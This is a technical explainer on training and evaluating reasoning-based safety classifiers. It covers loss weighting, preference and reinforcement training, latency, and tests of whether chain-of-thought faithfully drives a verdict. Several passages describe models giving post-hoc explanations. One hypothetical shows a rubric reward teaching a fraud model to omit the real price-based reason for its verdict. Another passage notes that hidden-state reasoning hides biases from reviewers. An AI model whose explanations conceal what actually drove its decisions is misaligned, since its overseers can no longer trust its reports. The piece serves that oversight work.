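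The standard loss averages over every token the student must write. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter model writes about 260 tokens per case, compared with 17 for a version without reasoning. If a trace has 260 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict accounts for 0.4 percent of the tokens averaged. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses the term "dilution" for the way long text dominates training and weakens the signal from the few tokens that matter most.

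Suppose, for illustration, that the student's loss averages 0.5 per reasoning token, for a total of 130 over 260 tokens, and that it is guessing between two verdicts, for a loss of 0.69. Learning to predict the correct verdict with certainty would reduce the total loss by 0.69. Imitating the teacher's wording slightly better, enough to cut the reasoning loss by 1 percent, would reduce it by 1.3, nearly twice as much, so training would favour writing more like the teacher over classifying better.

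The count of tokens somewhat overstates the problem. A trace usually ends by stating its conclusion, so the verdict after it is easy to predict and adds little loss. The decision is then made in a few words inside the trace, such as those that call the praise for the new neighbours sarcastic. These words are diluted too, because the standard loss gives them the same weight as "the" and "comment". The two-task format avoids part of this problem by giving the label its own loss term, which may be one reason it beat the single sequence.

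Several groups have changed the weights instead of the format. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, average the loss over the reasoning and over the answer separately, then combine the averages:

L = (1 − λ) × average loss on reasoning + λ × average loss on answer

They set λ to 0.5, so the answer gets half the weight however long the trace is. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, puts more weight on the reasoning at first and shifts it towards the answer as training continues.

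In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) train the student in two stages, first on both the reasoning and the answer, then only on the answer tokens, with the reasoning still in its input. Across five models, this improved a combined score for accuracy and correct format by about 5 percent on average. Skipping the first stage usually made answers more accurate but damaged the output's format. On a set of school mathematics problems, one 8-billion-parameter model kept to the required format 99.8 percent of the time when trained on both reasoning and answers, but only 59 percent when trained on answers alone. A developer who wants explanations as well as verdicts therefore can't simply leave the reasoning tokens out of training.

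None of these weights controls what the student bases its verdict on. Raising λ increases the penalty for a wrong verdict, and the student can avoid that penalty by making better use of the trace or by relying more on the price.

### ARBITER's competing hypotheses

ARBITER, the guard model that Islam and colleagues built, changes both the reasoning and the loss. They wanted the model to consider both possibilities instead of justifying a known label. Given only a user's prompt, it writes three short texts:

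- a safe hypothesis of up to 24 tokens, which makes the best case that the prompt is harmless;
- an unsafe hypothesis of up to 24 tokens, which makes the best case that it is harmful;
- a deliberation of up to 40 tokens, which compares the two.

It then names the winning hypothesis and gives a label. For unsafe prompts, it also lists the words that justify the label. Islam and colleagues test separately whether the verdict depends on those words.

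For the comment about the place of worship, the safe hypothesis might be that the reader welcomes the group, and the unsafe one that "as we all know" signals sarcasm. The model writes each hypothesis without seeing the other. The researchers then shuffle the two before the deliberation so that the model doesn't learn to favour a hypothesis because of its place in the order.

The traces come from ARBITER's own base model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It then trains on them using a method called LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. Since the model could already write such text, Islam and colleagues reasoned that it needed little further practice at it. Their loss has six parts:

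L = 0.1 × reasoning + 0.5 × winner + 1.0 × label + 1.0 × cited words + 0.1 × formatting + 0.2 × alignment

Each of the first five parts is an average over its own tokens, so a long trace counts no more than a short one. The alignment part pushes the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards that of the hypothesis that matches the correct label and, for unsafe prompts, towards that of the cited words. The exact weights matter little. Varying them one at a time kept the F1 score on a development set between 87.0 and 88.7, and setting all six to 1 gave 88.1. Most of the benefit apparently comes from averaging each part separately.

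An ablation, which tests what each part of a method contributes by removing or replacing it, separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the loss. These F1 scores are for models trained on AEGIS2.0, a collection of labelled prompts, and tested on it and on two collections they had not trained on.

| Reasoning and loss | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, standard loss | 83.94 | 82.81 | 71.53 |
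| Plain reasoning, standard loss | 83.63 | 79.84 | 58.72 |
| Plain reasoning, component-wise loss | 86.77 | 83.30 | 70.44 |
| Two hypotheses, standard loss | 77.83 | 81.63 | 68.56 |
| Two hypotheses, component-wise loss (ARBITER) | 87.09 | 84.37 | 71.85 |

With the standard loss, plain reasoning made the model worse. It scored 58.72 on ToxicChat, almost 13 points below the model without reasoning. Islam and colleagues repeated the comparison with models trained on the other two collections, and plain reasoning with the standard loss scored lower than no reasoning in all nine combinations of training and test data. Some of the differences were tiny, but when the model was trained and tested on ToxicChat, the score fell from 81.25 without reasoning to 52.61 with it.

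Changing only the loss undid most of the damage, which is good evidence for dilution. The component-wise loss improved the verdicts in 16 of 18 comparisons that kept the style of reasoning the same. The evidence that reasoning itself helps is weaker. ARBITER beat the model without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations, but four of those margins were under a point, and its scores vary by up to about a point between training runs. In the ninth, trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, ARBITER scored 68.76 and the model without reasoning scored 71.92. The ablation also lacks a model trained with the component-wise loss but without reasoning. Such a model might match ARBITER, since formatting tokens dilute the verdict even without a reasoning trace.

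The human evaluation of ARBITER's reasoning tests faithfulness more directly. Two annotators read its output on 200 test prompts. The winner matched the final label in 99.5 percent of cases, but the deliberation matched the label in only about 85 percent. The deliberation supported the correct answer in about 80 percent of cases, while on the full test set the model's labels were correct for about 86 percent of both safe and unsafe prompts. The labels thus appear to be more accurate than the reasoning that precedes them, which suggests that the model sometimes bases its label on something other than that reasoning.

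The training data may encourage this. The model writes its deliberation without seeing the label, but the correct label determines the winner that follows. If the deliberation favoured the wrong side and nobody removed the example, the model learned to argue for one answer and then give the other. The alignment part counters this by drawing the deliberation towards the correct label, which may improve agreement between the deliberation and the verdict without making the deliberation faithful.

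### Learning from the student's own attempts

During imitation, the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but at run time it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Developers therefore often add a stage in which the student writes its own answers and is trained on feedback about which were right.

In GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues had the imitation-trained student answer each training case several times. They kept the cases on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since these lie near its decision boundary, and paired a correct output with an incorrect one. Three further students, trained on different subsets of the data, supplied more such cases. This gave between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs, depending on the size of the model. The student then trained on the pairs with a form of direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

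L = −α log σ( β log [P(good) / P₀(good)] − β log [P(bad) / P₀(bad)] )

Here "good" is a whole output, including its reasoning, that reaches the correct verdict, and "bad" is one that reaches the wrong verdict. P is the probability the student now gives an output, and P₀ is the probability it gave the same output before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from P₀ to P. The loss falls as the good output becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The weight α runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for cases the student usually got wrong.

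Preference training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's F1, averaged over detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, only slightly, from 83.3 after imitation to 84.0. The smaller models also gained about a point or less. Imitation contributed more, though how much depends on the comparison. A label-only model trained on the same four datasets scored 67.5, but one trained on WildGuardTrain alone scored 78.9. Mixing the datasets had hurt the label-only model, so the 16-point gain over the mixed version overstates what the reasoning added.

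Preference training rewards text that precedes a correct verdict, even if the argument in it is poor. The student then learns to prefer the poor argument along with the verdict. Filtering by correct answer can also let poor arguments into the training data.

### Reinforcement learning for moderation

Reinforcement learning replaces pairs with a numerical reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, applied it to three tasks from Meta's platforms, each a yes-or-no question about whether content breaks a policy. Their models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each case the model writes a group of outputs, and output i receives a reward Rᵢ. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the rest:

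Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With this kind of reward, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and often had almost nothing before the verdict. The rate of factual errors also fell, but mostly because shorter texts contain fewer statements that can be wrong. Liu, Lu and colleagues describe the remaining explanations as increasingly post-hoc, written to fit the correct label. However, they used models to grade the text, and by "faithfulness" they mean whether the model follows its instructions.

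Imitation before reinforcement learning kept the explanations well organised, but more of their statements lacked support in the policy. The researchers therefore combined four equally weighted rewards:

R = ¼ × accuracy + ¼ × format + ¼ × length + ¼ × rubric

The student receives the accuracy reward for a correct verdict, the format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required structure, and the length reward for keeping the text within a target length range. It receives the rubric reward for reasoning that follows the instructions and applies the policy's criteria correctly, according to another language model or human annotations.

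On one task, an 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.49 with the accuracy and format rewards. Adding the length reward left it at 0.49, and then adding the rubric raised it to 0.61. The corresponding scores for a 7-billion-parameter model were 0.47, 0.54 and 0.60. Rewarding better reasoning therefore seems to have improved the verdicts as well, although the uncertainty is large. The interval for the 8-billion-parameter model runs from 0.41 to 0.58 without the two extra rewards and from 0.51 to 0.71 with them.

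The method needs few labels. Models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 on one task and 200 on another) often matched models that had imitated tens of thousands. On one task, the researchers had a model answer each of 677 cases six times and kept the 61 on which its verdicts differed. Training on these 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. This may be because of how the advantage is calculated. If every output in a group has the same verdict, they all get the same accuracy reward, so the model can't learn from that reward.

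This matters to a platform whose policy experts can label only a few hundred cases a week, but the method uses more computation to make up for having fewer labels. On the same task, recall at 90 percent precision was 0.18 with 16 outputs per case and 0.65 with 64. Much of the improvement may also be greater consistency. On another task, a single output was correct 72 percent of the time after imitation and 82 percent after reinforcement learning. Liu, Lu and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing more reliably among answers it could already produce, which would not require it to reason differently.

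Generating the reasoning before the verdict also makes it harder to choose a threshold. When a trace ends with the conclusion that a comment breaks the policy, the model gives the matching verdict a probability close to 1, even if another trace would have ended with the opposite conclusion. This leaves the operator with few intermediate scores. To address this, the researchers sampled several traces and averaged the resulting probabilities. With four traces, recall at 90 percent precision rose by 0.05 on one task.

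A reward on the verdict alone puts no direct pressure on the explanation to be faithful, because two outputs with the same verdict earn the same reward whatever reasons they give. Reasoning that helps the model reach correct verdicts may survive, but so may text that has no effect on them. The other three rewards depend on the text, and none of them checks what caused the verdict. Suppose the shop trained its student with all four, and the student still flagged the 940-dollar order because of its price. It could explain the verdict in two ways:

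| Reward | Explanation cites the device and address | Explanation admits the price rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Paid | Paid |
| Format | Paid | Paid |
| Length | Paid | Paid |
| Rubric | Paid | Probably not paid |

The shop's policy doesn't cover orders just under 1,000 dollars, so a judge that checks the reasoning against the policy would mark down the explanation that states the rule. In this case, the rubric would train the student to omit the real reason for its verdict.

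## Deciding whether the model should write its reasoning before each verdict

A student model trained on reasoning traces can write out its reasoning before every verdict, do so only for some cases, or answer directly. Writing the reasoning takes time and computation, so the choice depends on whether it improves the verdicts and whether anyone needs to read it.

### The same-base comparison

Many published comparisons are between a reasoning guard model and an older classifier with a different size, architecture and training set, and any of those differences could explain the result. A same-base comparison rules them out because both models start as copies of one pretrained model and are trained on the same cases, with the same settings and for the same number of passes. One copy learns to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learns to write only the verdict.

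Na ran this comparison in June 2026 on GuardReasoner's training data. Na trained each version three times with different random seeds, making one pass over the data each time. The scores below are F1, averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
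| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

For Llama, reasoning made no measurable difference. It lowered T5's score by seven points, but Na treats that result only as supporting evidence, because T5 may have made errors when it had to continue its own text instead of the teacher's. ModernBERT has no reasoning version because it is an encoder, a model that reads the whole input at once and outputs a score for each category but can't write a trace. The trained encoder, LeanGuard, scored slightly higher than the released GuardReasoner models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (82.05 and 82.50). But LeanGuard's pretraining is more recent, so Na concludes only that a small encoder is good enough for these benchmarks.

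These results cast further doubt on the GuardReasoner paper's label-only baseline, an 8-billion-parameter model with an F1 of 67.5. Na's label-only Llama has less than a sixth as many parameters but scored 81.42 under nearly the same protocol.

Na's controlled comparisons only cover models of 1.24 billion parameters or fewer, because the study has no version of the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner trained only on labels. Na tested fine-tuning on reasoning traces, but not models that use tools, check their answers with a second model or reason at greater length. Na also says the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

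Na also tested how errors in the training labels affect LeanGuard, by flipping a share of the labels at random and retraining the encoder. Its F1 fell from 83.04 with the original labels to 82.16 with 10 percent flipped and 80.56 with 30 percent flipped. A label-only T5 lost almost twice as much for each additional 10 percent flipped. This is encouraging for a shop whose fraud labels contain errors, but Na reports no such test for a reasoning guard, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to bad labels.

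### Where written reasoning helps

*Safety Through Reasoning* made a similar comparison with a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the results favour reasoning somewhat more. The researchers tested each version on standard safety benchmarks and on policies it had not seen in training. These are F1 scores:

| Training and use | Standard benchmarks | Unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
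| Verdicts alone, all the data | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning, all the data | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained in both modes, answering directly | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning first | 84.6 | 86.8 |

On the standard benchmarks, reasoning added less than a point, and a single sentence of about 15 tokens worked as well as a full trace of about 300. The gain was larger on unfamiliar policies, and nearly all of it came from one of the two collections, CoSA, where F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2. CoSA's policies can contradict what the model learned in training, for example by permitting slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. Reasoning first may help the model apply the given policy instead of relying on its training. CoSA scores also varied more between repeated runs than the others,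 by about two points for the reasoning model.

The last two rows come from a single model, trained on half the cases with reasoning and half without. A marker at the start of each input indicated whether to write reasoning. When the model answered directly, it still outscored the model trained without traces, which fits the earlier evidence that training on traces can improve a student's verdicts even if it doesn't write them at run time. An operator could run such a model in direct mode, then turn on reasoning after a policy change until new training data is ready.

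*Safety Through Reasoning* also presents its need for few training examples as an advantage of reasoning. But its main results don't include a label-only model trained on 5,000 examples, so we can't tell from them how much of the reduction in data is due to the traces. Label-only models may also need less data than developers usually give them. LeanGuard reached 81.43 with a quarter of its training data, only about 1.5 points below its score with all of it.

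Earlier research on prompting gives one explanation for the uneven gains. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answering directly and writing a chain of thought first. Writing the chain raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking the state of a coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with the chain and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam, up to 95 percent of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

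Sprague and colleagues traced most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to carrying out intermediate calculations. Deciding whether "Such peaceful neighbours, as we all know" is sarcastic involves no such calculation. The models in that study are old, and they were prompted to reason rather than trained on reasoning traces, so the numbers may not apply to a distilled student.

Some classification policies have several steps. For example, the shop might block an order if the device is new and the address is distant, unless the customer confirmed either one in the past 30 days, but never block orders under 50 dollars. The model then has to check four conditions and combine them in the right order. Na expects reasoning to help with policies like this, and with cases that require looking something up, but did not test that. A developer can test it by running the same-base comparison on the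 shop's own orders and reporting results separately for orders that involve exceptions.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Reasoning can considerably hurt a classifier's performance when an operator sets a strict threshold to keep false alarms rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied this in safety classification and in checking whether an answer agrees with its source documents. They ran models with reasoning on and off, and scored each case by the probability the model gave to the "unsafe" or "unsupported" label.

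Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but it made an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier miss more unsafe cases when false positives had to be rare. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier with reasoning caught 76.9 percent of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 15.3 percent of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged no more than 1 percent of safe cases, it caught 13.8 percent of unsafe ones. With reasoning turned off, it caught 40.0 percent at the same false-positive rate.

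The drop comes from the near-certain scores that models tend to give after writing a trace. In one example, the probability a model gave that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9 percent to 99 percent as the model wrote. Chegini and colleagues found the same steady rise, on average, across the cases that models wrongly flagged. With reasoning off, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and models tended to be less confident in their wrong verdicts.

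Extreme scores lower recall at a fixed false-positive rate because some harmless messages end up with the very highest scores. If 2 percent of harmless messages score 0.99, the operator must set the threshold above 0.99 to keep false alarms at 1 percent, and this also lets through every harmful message that scored 0.99 or less. Recall would not change if the extreme scores kept the cases in the same order, because it depends only on how the cases are ranked.

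One exception to this effect is CovidQA, a set of medical questions. At the same 1 percent false-positive rate, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ caught 70.6 percent of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6 percent without. Even at the default threshold, QwQ rarely flagged supported answers in this set, so few of them were near the top of the ranking.

Of the remedies Chegini and colleagues tried, averaging the model's scores with and without reasoning worked best. It raised recall on CovidQA to 79.2 percent and avoided most of the loss on datasets where reasoning hurt performance, though it takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone. Telling QwQ to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90 percent certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5 to 40.1 percent on one benchmark, but direct answers still did better overall. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked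 less well than using the label's probability, and on several datasets its recall was zero at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

Na found a similar gap. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of harmful cases and the reasoning guard caught 10.1 percent. Suppose a platform screens a million messages, of which 2,000 are harmful, and these rates carry over:

| | LeanGuard | Reasoning guard |
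|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 896 | 202 |
| Harmful messages missed | 1,104 | 1,798 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| False alarms per harmful message caught | 11 | 49 |

Human reviewers would face about the same workload in both cases but find more than four times as much harmful content with LeanGuard. Some of the gap may come from the architecture, because this result compares an encoder with a model that writes text. Chegini and colleagues held the type of model constant, and recall still fell by almost two thirds.

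### What the reasoning costs to run

The measured time per case depends heavily on how many cases the hardware handles at once. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, timed GuardReasoner against their own model, CoLaGuard. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, timed ARBITER against its successor, LR-Guard. The faster models, CoLaGuard and LR-Guard, replace written reasoning with internal computation. The table gives seconds per case for models with 8 billion parameters.

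| Comparison | Written reasoning | Faster alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner and CoLaGuard | 4.41 | 0.34 |
| ARBITER and LR-Guard, one case at a time | 9.82 | 0.51 |
| ARBITER and LR-Guard, batches of 50 | 0.664 | 0.061 |
| *Safety Through Reasoning*, full traces and no reasoning | 0.051 | 0.019 |

The batch figures are averages per case, so they don't show how long a user waits. At 0.664 seconds per case, ARBITER takes about 33 seconds to finish a batch of 50, which might suit a nightly review of comments but not a checkout. Processing a million messages would occupy one high-end graphics processor for about 184 hours with ARBITER, compared with 17 with LR-Guard.

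In *Safety Through Reasoning*, full traces increased the time per case by 171 percent and one-sentence traces by 35 percent, on eight processors that handled many cases at once. These increases are far below Na's estimate of a hundredfold increase in compute. Na's formula assumes that generating each token takes as much compute as reading the whole input, but serving software can store the results of reading the input and reuse them. The model still has to generate tokens one after another, which is why the delay is so long when it handles one case at a time.

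Islam and colleagues acknowledge in their ARBITER paper that any gain from reasoning must justify this cost. For a fixed policy with plenty of labelled examples, the evidence favours a label-only model as the default. Reasoning is easier to justify when the policy changes often, labels are scarce or someone will read the text.

### Sending only some cases to a reasoning model

Fast classifiers can choose which cases a reasoning model reviews, as they do for OpenAI's internal tool Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then classifies under a detailed policy. The developers tune the small classifiers for high recall because content they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene afterward. Even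 so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total compute in some launches.

Suppose the fast classifier forwards 30,000 of the million messages, including 1,900 of the 2,000 harmful ones. ARBITER would need about five and a half hours to process these, instead of 184 hours for the full million. If the reasoning model then caught 80 percent of the harmful messages it received and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, the platform would catch 1,520 harmful messages with 1,405 false alarms. These rates are invented, and the reasoning model would probably make more mistakes than usual, because the harmless messages it receives already looked suspicious to the fast classifier.

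In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models that follow the same approach as Safety Reasoner. They take the operator's policy as input along with each case, so the operator can change the policy without retraining them. OpenAI recommends them for new kinds of harm, subtle cases and platforms with few labelled examples.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) shows how hard the task is. In one internal test, each model applied several policies to a text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model it came from and 52.2 percent for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

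The report also warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the operator supplied. A platform that shows this text to reviewers should therefore check it against the policy. Messages that the fast classifier lets through get no explanation.

### Keeping the reasoning in training

Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses the model's reasoning output only during training. Afterward, the model runs as fast as an ordinary classifier and handles 96 to 142 times as many cases per second as the same model writing out a chain of thought.

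The gains depended on the task and the size of the model. The largest was on COPA, a test of cause and effect, where a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 72.2 to 89.2 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model didn't improve on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Both 8-billion-parameter students in the study slightly outscored their teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the average of seven tasks, but the teacher was used without task-specific training.

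This design suits a checkout filter that only has to approve or block orders. If a customer later asks why the shop blocked the 940-dollar order, the operator could turn the reasoning output back on, but that text would not have affected the decision, because the verdict is computed from the model's internal state at the end of the order's text, before any reasoning begins.

### Reasoning in hidden states

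CoLaGuard does some step-by-step computation at run time without writing it out. A language model represents each position in the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Normally, it uses the hidden state to choose a token, then reads that token as its next input. CoLaGuard instead feeds a version of the hidden state back in as the next input, six times, before giving its verdict.

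Sai and colleagues trained it in stages. The model first learned to write GuardReasoner's traces in full. They then replaced the first reasoning step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning remained. At each stage the model had to predict the verdict and whatever was left of the trace, which pushed it to carry the missing steps internally.

The model learned to process tokens in pretraining, so a direct copy of the hidden state is poorly suited as input. CoLaGuard therefore blends each hidden state with an average of the tokens that state makes likely. This raised F1, averaged over prompts and replies, from 81.82 to 83.78. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, scored 83.77 but took about 13 times as long.

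It is less clear that the hidden steps are necessary. When Sai and colleagues cut them from six to none in the finished model, F1 fell to 80.92, so the model does use them. But it was trained with six steps, and a model trained to answer without any might have scored as well. The only direct classifier in their speed comparison, Llama Guard 3, scored 75.55, but it was trained on different data. They did not report results for a label-only model trained on their own data, the control that changed the interpretation of the results in Na's study.

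Reviewers also cannot read hidden reasoning. Sai and colleagues warn that biases learned from the teacher's traces may be harder to detect in CoLaGuard than in a model that writes out its reasoning.

### Rebuilding a readable trace on demand

LR-Guard writes out its reasoning only when someone asks for it. Its teacher, ARBITER, writes two hypotheses and a deliberation. LR-Guard replaces these with 32 special tokens that it reads after the prompt, with eight for each hypothesis and 16 for the deliberation. The tokens are always the same, but the hidden states at their positions depend on the prompt. The model processes all 32 in a single pass, then names the winning hypothesis and gives its label. If the prompt is unsafe, it also lists the suspicious phrases.

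Training pushes the hidden states in each group towards ARBITER's hidden states for the corresponding text. It also fits a second set of added parameters to reproduce ARBITER's text from LR-Guard's stored computation. When a reviewer requests a trace, the system switches to these parameters and writes the two hypotheses and the deliberation. It does this after the verdict, so the trace can't change the verdict. For one case at a time, a verdict takes 0.51 seconds without the trace and 2.80 seconds with it. The winner alone takes 0.07 seconds. LR-Guard scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test data.

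Islam and colleagues compared the rebuilt traces with the ones ARBITER wrote for the same prompts. Their average similarity in meaning was between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. One annotator read 100 examples and judged that all three parts kept the teacher's meaning in 72 percent of them. The rebuilt deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's own label in 85 percent.

These results show that LR-Guard can reproduce what its teacher, ARBITER, would have written. They don't show whether the text reflects what caused LR-Guard's verdict. The component that writes the trace has access to the stored prompt as well as the hidden states, so it could imitate ARBITER well from the prompt alone. ARBITER's text may itself be unfaithful, in which case a perfect copy would be too. LR-Guard also learns its verdicts partly from the correct labels but its traces from ARBITER, so where ARBITER was wrong,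 the labels train it toward one verdict and the traces train it to write reasoning for another.

Suppose the shop built a fraud model this way, and its hidden states mainly recorded that the 940-dollar order was just under 1,000 dollars. The teacher's trace would mention the new device and the distant address, and so would the rebuilt trace. The rebuilt trace would therefore score highly for similarity to the teacher's, even though it left out the price.

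Islam and colleagues tested whether the hidden states affect the verdict by replacing the states for one prompt with those from another of similar length. States from a prompt with the same label raised the model's confidence in the correct answer on average, and states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The hidden states therefore influence the verdict, but the experiment measured only the label's probability, not the rebuilt text. A stronger test would rebuild the trace after each swap and check whether its reasons change along with the verdict.

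## Testing whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning

A student model that writes its reasoning before its verdict may not use that reasoning to reach the verdict. A tester can check this by editing the reasoning, keeping the case fixed, and seeing whether the verdict changes. For the 940-dollar order, the tester leaves the price, the device and the address as they are and edits only what the student wrote about them. Editing the order itself tests whether the explanation names the details that drove the verdict.

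Most of these tests end by forcing the student to give a verdict. The tester gives it the case and the altered reasoning, adds the words that normally introduce the verdict, and reads the probability of each label. Recording these numbers is useful because an edit can lower the probability of "fraud" from 99 to 60 percent without changing the label.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

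*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four such tests. The researchers applied them to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences.

The early-answering test forces the model to answer with an empty trace, then again after each sentence of the trace is added. If the answer stops changing after the first sentence, the later sentences probably didn't affect it. The full trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

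To add a mistake, the tester has another model rewrite one sentence so that it is wrong, for example "the customer has used this device for years". The student then continues its reasoning from that point and answers. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was 7.2 percent, but the altered working led to 6 percent, which was not an option, and the model chose 4.67 percent. A student can also correct the mistake as it continues, so its verdict can stay the same even though it used the text. Forcing a second verdict immediately after the altered sentence helps detect this.

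The table gives results for five of the eight question sets. Reliance is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the trace. Zero means no answer changed.

| Question set | Reliance, early answering | Reliance, added mistake | Accuracy change from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
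| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

A model can therefore rely on its written reasoning without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it made the answers worse. A guard model that scores no better with reasoning than without it may still base its verdicts on that reasoning.

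The paraphrasing test checks whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. A second model, which can't see the question, rewords the beginning of the trace, and the first model continues from there. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the question sets. The filler test replaces the trace with rows of dots to check whether the extra computation alone is enough. The dots gave no improvement, but the tested model had never learned to use them, whereas LR-Guard learned in training to compute with its fixed tokens.

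Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often a model's answer changed when it reasoned first. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reliance on the written reasoning fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. A model that can already answer a question gains less from reasoning first. The smallest students aren't necessarily the most faithful, though. On most of the question sets, models below 13 billion parameters relied on the written reasoning less than the 13-billion-parameter model did, probably because they couldn't yet make use of it.

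### Two traps in classification

Multiple-choice questions have several possible answers, and the correct one varies. A fraud classifier has two labels and gives one of them nearly all the time, so most verdicts will match before and after an edit whatever the edit does. If the student flags a share p of orders with its own reasoning and a share q with altered reasoning, and the two sets of verdicts are unrelated, they still agree with probability

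pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p and q are both 1 percent, the agreement is 98 percent. An edit could even destroy the student's ability to detect fraud while changing few of its verdicts. For example, if the student normally flags 1 percent of orders but labels every order legitimate once the shop replaces its traces with dots, 99 percent of its verdicts stay the same. The shop should therefore test equal numbers of flagged and approved orders, and report separately how many verdicts change in each direction.

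The other problem is a trace that states its verdict at the start. If the student begins with "This order looks fraudulent" and then discusses the device and the address, every cut after the first sentence leaves that statement in place. The student only has to repeat it, so the verdict will look stable even if the later sentences could have changed it. Only the cut before the first sentence is informative. Lanham and colleagues had a similar problem at the end of the trace. Their model almost always stated its answer in the last few sentences, so a rewording of the whole trace would still have contained the answer. They therefore reworded only the beginning.

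A tester can record where the verdict first appears in each trace and count only the cuts before that point. ARBITER's traces give the winning hypothesis before the label, so the last useful cut comes before the winner is given. A tester can also delete the sentences that state the verdict, but the student's output may then change because of the gap as well as the missing information.

### What a stable verdict means

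Na used two other measurements to argue that a reasoning guard's text is post-hoc. The first was resampling, in which the guard writes several new traces for the same input and the tester takes the majority verdict. This changed the verdict on 5.08 percent of inputs.

The second measurement used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. Na trained it on hidden states from the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concluded that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the reasoning.

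Neither result shows that the reasoning is post-hoc. Resampled traces can lead to the same verdict because each contains sound reasoning from the same facts. If ten people add up the same column of figures correctly, they all get the same total, but each total still depends on the addition. Na defines post-hoc reasoning by comparing the final verdict with the one the guard would give from the input alone. Resampling only compares verdicts given after reasoning, so it doesn't measure the verdict from the input alone.

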